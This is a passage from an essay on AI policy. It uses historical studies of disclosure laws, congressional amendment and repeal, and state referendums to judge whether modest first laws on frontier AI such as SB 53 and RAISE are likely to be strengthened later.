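Hand-picked histories can't show how often a first law stalls. Suppose legislatures had passed 200 modest first laws and strengthened 180 of them within five years. A historian could still pick four of the strengthened laws and four of the other 20. Judging from those eight cases, a reader would conclude that half of all first laws stall, when the true share is one in ten.

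Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, avoided part of this problem by comparing eighteen American and international disclosure policies, some successful and some not. In their chapter *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* (2009), they look at how fifteen of the American policies developed, and count a policy as improving if it covers more of the problem it addresses, its information becomes more accurate, and more people use it.

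Disclosure of corporate finances, mortgage lending and school performance improved in all three respects. Disclosure of toxic chemicals, campaign donations and nutritional content improved in only some. Reporting on workplace hazards and labor unions' finances changed little. These are the chapter's examples rather than a full count, so they don't give a precise rate of stagnation, but they show that it was neither universal nor rare.

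The comparison suggests that a disclosure policy tends to improve steadily when it has the support of both organized users of the information and companies that benefit from fuller disclosure, usually because it makes them look better than their rivals. A policy supported only by organized users strengthens and weakens as scandals come and go, and one without either group's support weakens over time.

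The law on disclosing union finances is an example of decay. Congress required unions to publish financial reports in 1959, after Senate hearings on corruption. Until 2000, members who wanted to see a report had to visit a government office or pay by the page for a copy, which often ran to more than a hundred pages. Few members asked for improvements, and few unions had any reason to offer them. The first major change came in 2003, 44 years after the law passed, and nonunion businesses wanted it more than union members did.

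Laws on publishing the addresses of released sex offenders developed very differently. Washington State passed one of the first in 1990, and its legislature amended it in 1994, 1997, 1999, 2001, 2002 and 2005, usually to make more information public. Opposition was weak because the people whose information was published had almost no political influence. AI developers, by contrast, have a great deal of it.

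Nutrition labels are a closer comparison. Some food companies came to support a federal labeling rule to avoid having to follow different state rules, and several of the largest later pushed to extend labels to sectors Congress had exempted. OpenAI has also argued for consistent state laws, and in 2026 it asked California to add duties to SB 53. Fung and colleagues observe that companies generally start to benefit from disclosure only after they have accepted and adapted to it. If so, a weak first law can create supporters for a stronger one, but not right away.

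Frontier AI laws also have organized users of a kind. Advocacy groups, auditors and researchers read safety frameworks, though ordinary customers don't, and several of these groups campaigned for the Illinois audit. That gives these laws better prospects than union reporting had.

The history of financial disclosure gives reason for less optimism, though, because the law that Congress strengthened fastest still had gaps that lasted for decades. Congress gave the SEC authority over accounting standards in 1934, but companies kept broad discretion over their accounts for about forty years. Until 1963 they didn't even have to reveal which accounting methods they used. Most improvements followed a crisis. When the share prices of conglomerates collapsed in the late 1960s, Congress required disclosure of tender offers (public offers to buy a company's shares) that would change ownership of more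 than 10% of the company's stock. Two years later it lowered the threshold to 5%.

The chapter says that disclosure systems in general are "typically neglected" after a crisis passes, which sounds like legislative fatigue. But a disclosure policy can improve in all three respects without becoming a substantive mandate. Better frameworks under SB 53 would count as improvement even if no law ever set a safety standard.

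### How often Congress changes major laws

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, tracked when Congress amended its significant laws and estimated what made amendment more likely. Laws were more likely to be amended if different parties controlled the branches of government when they passed, or if the House and Senate were ideologically far apart. A strong, united coalition can write a law that protects its preferences from later change, but a compromise leaves more people wanting to revise it. Later political conditions, court decisions and features of the law also mattered.

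The two researchers reached the same conclusion about divided government in a follow-up project, whose report appears on Grantome, a database of research grants.

If this carried over to the states, SB 53 and RAISE might last a long time unchanged, because Democrats controlled both legislatures and both governorships. But party control is a poor measure of agreement here, since Newsom had vetoed SB 53's predecessor and Hochul rewrote RAISE. Both laws look more like compromises between people who disagreed, and in Maltzman and Shipan's account, later lawmakers reopen such compromises.

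The political scientist Jordan Ragusa studied repeal instead of amendment. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), he describes tracking when Congress formally repealed at least one provision of each landmark federal law enacted from 1951 to 2006. The risk of such a repeal rose for about ten years after a law passed and then declined. According to Good Authority, it peaked at about 13% in each two-year Congress and was perhaps 3% after 40 years. Even at a constant 13% risk over the first five Congresses, about half of the laws would have gone ten years with no provision repealed.

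Ragusa found that divided government made laws more durable over the long run. This seems to contradict Maltzman and Shipan, but the studies measured different things. A compromise may lead to frequent adjustments while giving both parties a reason not to repeal it.

Neither measure separates strengthening from weakening well enough to settle whether a first law makes later ones less likely. Maltzman and Shipan count a law as changed whether Congress strengthened or weakened it. A repeal can also be minor. Ragusa gives the example of a provision of the 2010 health care law that would have made businesses file tax forms for anyone who sold them more than $600 of goods. Congress repealed it in 2011, and the rest of the law remained in force.

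Both studies are evidence against the idea that lawmakers stop legislating on a subject once they have passed a law on it. The risk of repeal grew over the first decade, so a law that is unchanged after two or three years may still change, and it is far too early to say that SB 53 has settled anything.

### Policies that barely passed or barely failed

None of these studies includes a comparison with places where the first law failed. Research on state referendums comes closer to making that comparison. *How long do policy changes matter new paper*, a summary posted on a discussion site, describes a study of referendums since 1900 in a group of American states. The study is limited to votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure that gets 50.5% of the vote is probably very similar to one that gets 49.5%, so if their later histories differ, the likely reason is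 that one passed.

A century later, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Most of the failed policies that eventually became law did so in the first few years or decades. The study's explanation for this persistence is that people stop paying attention to an issue once the vote is over.

Attention seems to fade whether a bill passes or fails, so rejecting a weak AI bill in the hope of a better one doesn't keep attention on the subject. But the study followed the same policy over time and didn't examine whether a stronger one succeeded it. It also suggests that bad provisions last, which is a reason to worry more about a preemption clause than about a modest reporting duty.

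The same method could test legislative fatigue directly. A researcher would compare states where a modest measure narrowly passed with states where one narrowly failed, counting the stronger measures each state adopted in the next ten years. If fatigue is real, the states where the modest measure passed should have adopted fewer stronger measures. There are too few frontier AI laws for this test, but plenty of older referendums.

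### Four conditions compared

Four conditions might separate the first laws that stalled from those that didn't: a clause barring stronger rules, an agency with staff and power to write rules, a way around the legislature, and a focusing event. The table counts state and foreign laws as a way around Congress because both put pressure on companies to accept a national rule.

| First law | Time to a stronger law | Preemption clause | Agency with staff and rulemaking power | Way around the legislature | Focusing event |
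|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drugs, 1906 | 32 years | None on Congress | Staff, but weak powers | None used | Drug deaths in 1937 |
| Cigarettes, 1965 | 5 years | Strong | Yes, but barred from requiring warnings in advertisements | A citizen's complaint to another agency | Surgeon general's report, before the law |
| Chemicals, 1976 | 40 years | Limited | Yes, but it lost in court | State and European rules | No single event |
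| Children's privacy, 1998 | None after nearly 28 years | Limited | Yes, but it can't raise the age limit | State laws | No single event |
| Securities, 1933 | 1 year | None on Congress | Yes | None used | Pecora's hearings |
| California privacy, 2018 | 2 years | Local rules only | Attorney general at first, an agency from 2020 | Ballot initiative | Cambridge Analytica, before the law |
| Virginia privacy model, 2021 | 1 to 3 years in the quickest states | None on other states | None in Virginia | None in Virginia | No single event |
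| Data breaches, 2002 | 2 years | None on other states | None | Other states' laws | Payroll breach in 2002, ChoicePoint in 2005 |
| SB 53, 2025 | None yet; stricter bills proposed | Local rules only | Emergency services office, with narrow rulemaking power | Ballot initiative | Hacking incidents of 2026 |
| RAISE, 2025 | None yet; audit bill proposed | None on the legislature | New office that can write rules, first full-time hire in September 2026 | No statewide initiative | Hacking incidents of 2026 |
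| SB 315, 2026 | None yet | Local rules only | A state office receives reports and the attorney general enforces the law | Initiative not available for ordinary laws | Mythos before the law, hacking incidents after it |

Whether a law had an agency doesn't predict which group it falls into. All four of the delayed laws had one, while the breach law and Virginia's privacy law were strengthened without one. This counts somewhat against the theory that a new office will press for wider powers, and it suggests that New York's AI office may matter less than its supporters hope. An agency's powers seem to matter more than its existence. The SEC could fill gaps in the law by writing rules, although it was often slow to do so, whereas the agency enforcing the children's privacy law can't change the age limit, however many staff it has.

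Preemption is a better guide to whether a weak first law will block stronger ones. None of the laws that were quickly strengthened barred states from going further, but the cigarette law, the clearest case of a weak law blocking a stronger one, did. Focusing events helped in several cases on both sides of the table, but they can take decades to occur. The 1937 drug deaths came 31 years after the first law.

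These patterns are suggestions at best, because they come from only eight older laws, chosen because their outcomes were already known. By these patterns, SB 53 is in a fairly good position to be strengthened, since California has a ballot initiative, recent incidents to respond to and no clause that binds its own legislature. In practice, only campaigners who can pay for an initiative can use that route, but the Legislative Analyst's Office has already assessed one proposal on frontier AI. New York and Illinois lack that option and would have to rely on their legislatures. Congress could change the most important entry in the table for all three states by passing the FRONTIER Act with its preemption clause intact.
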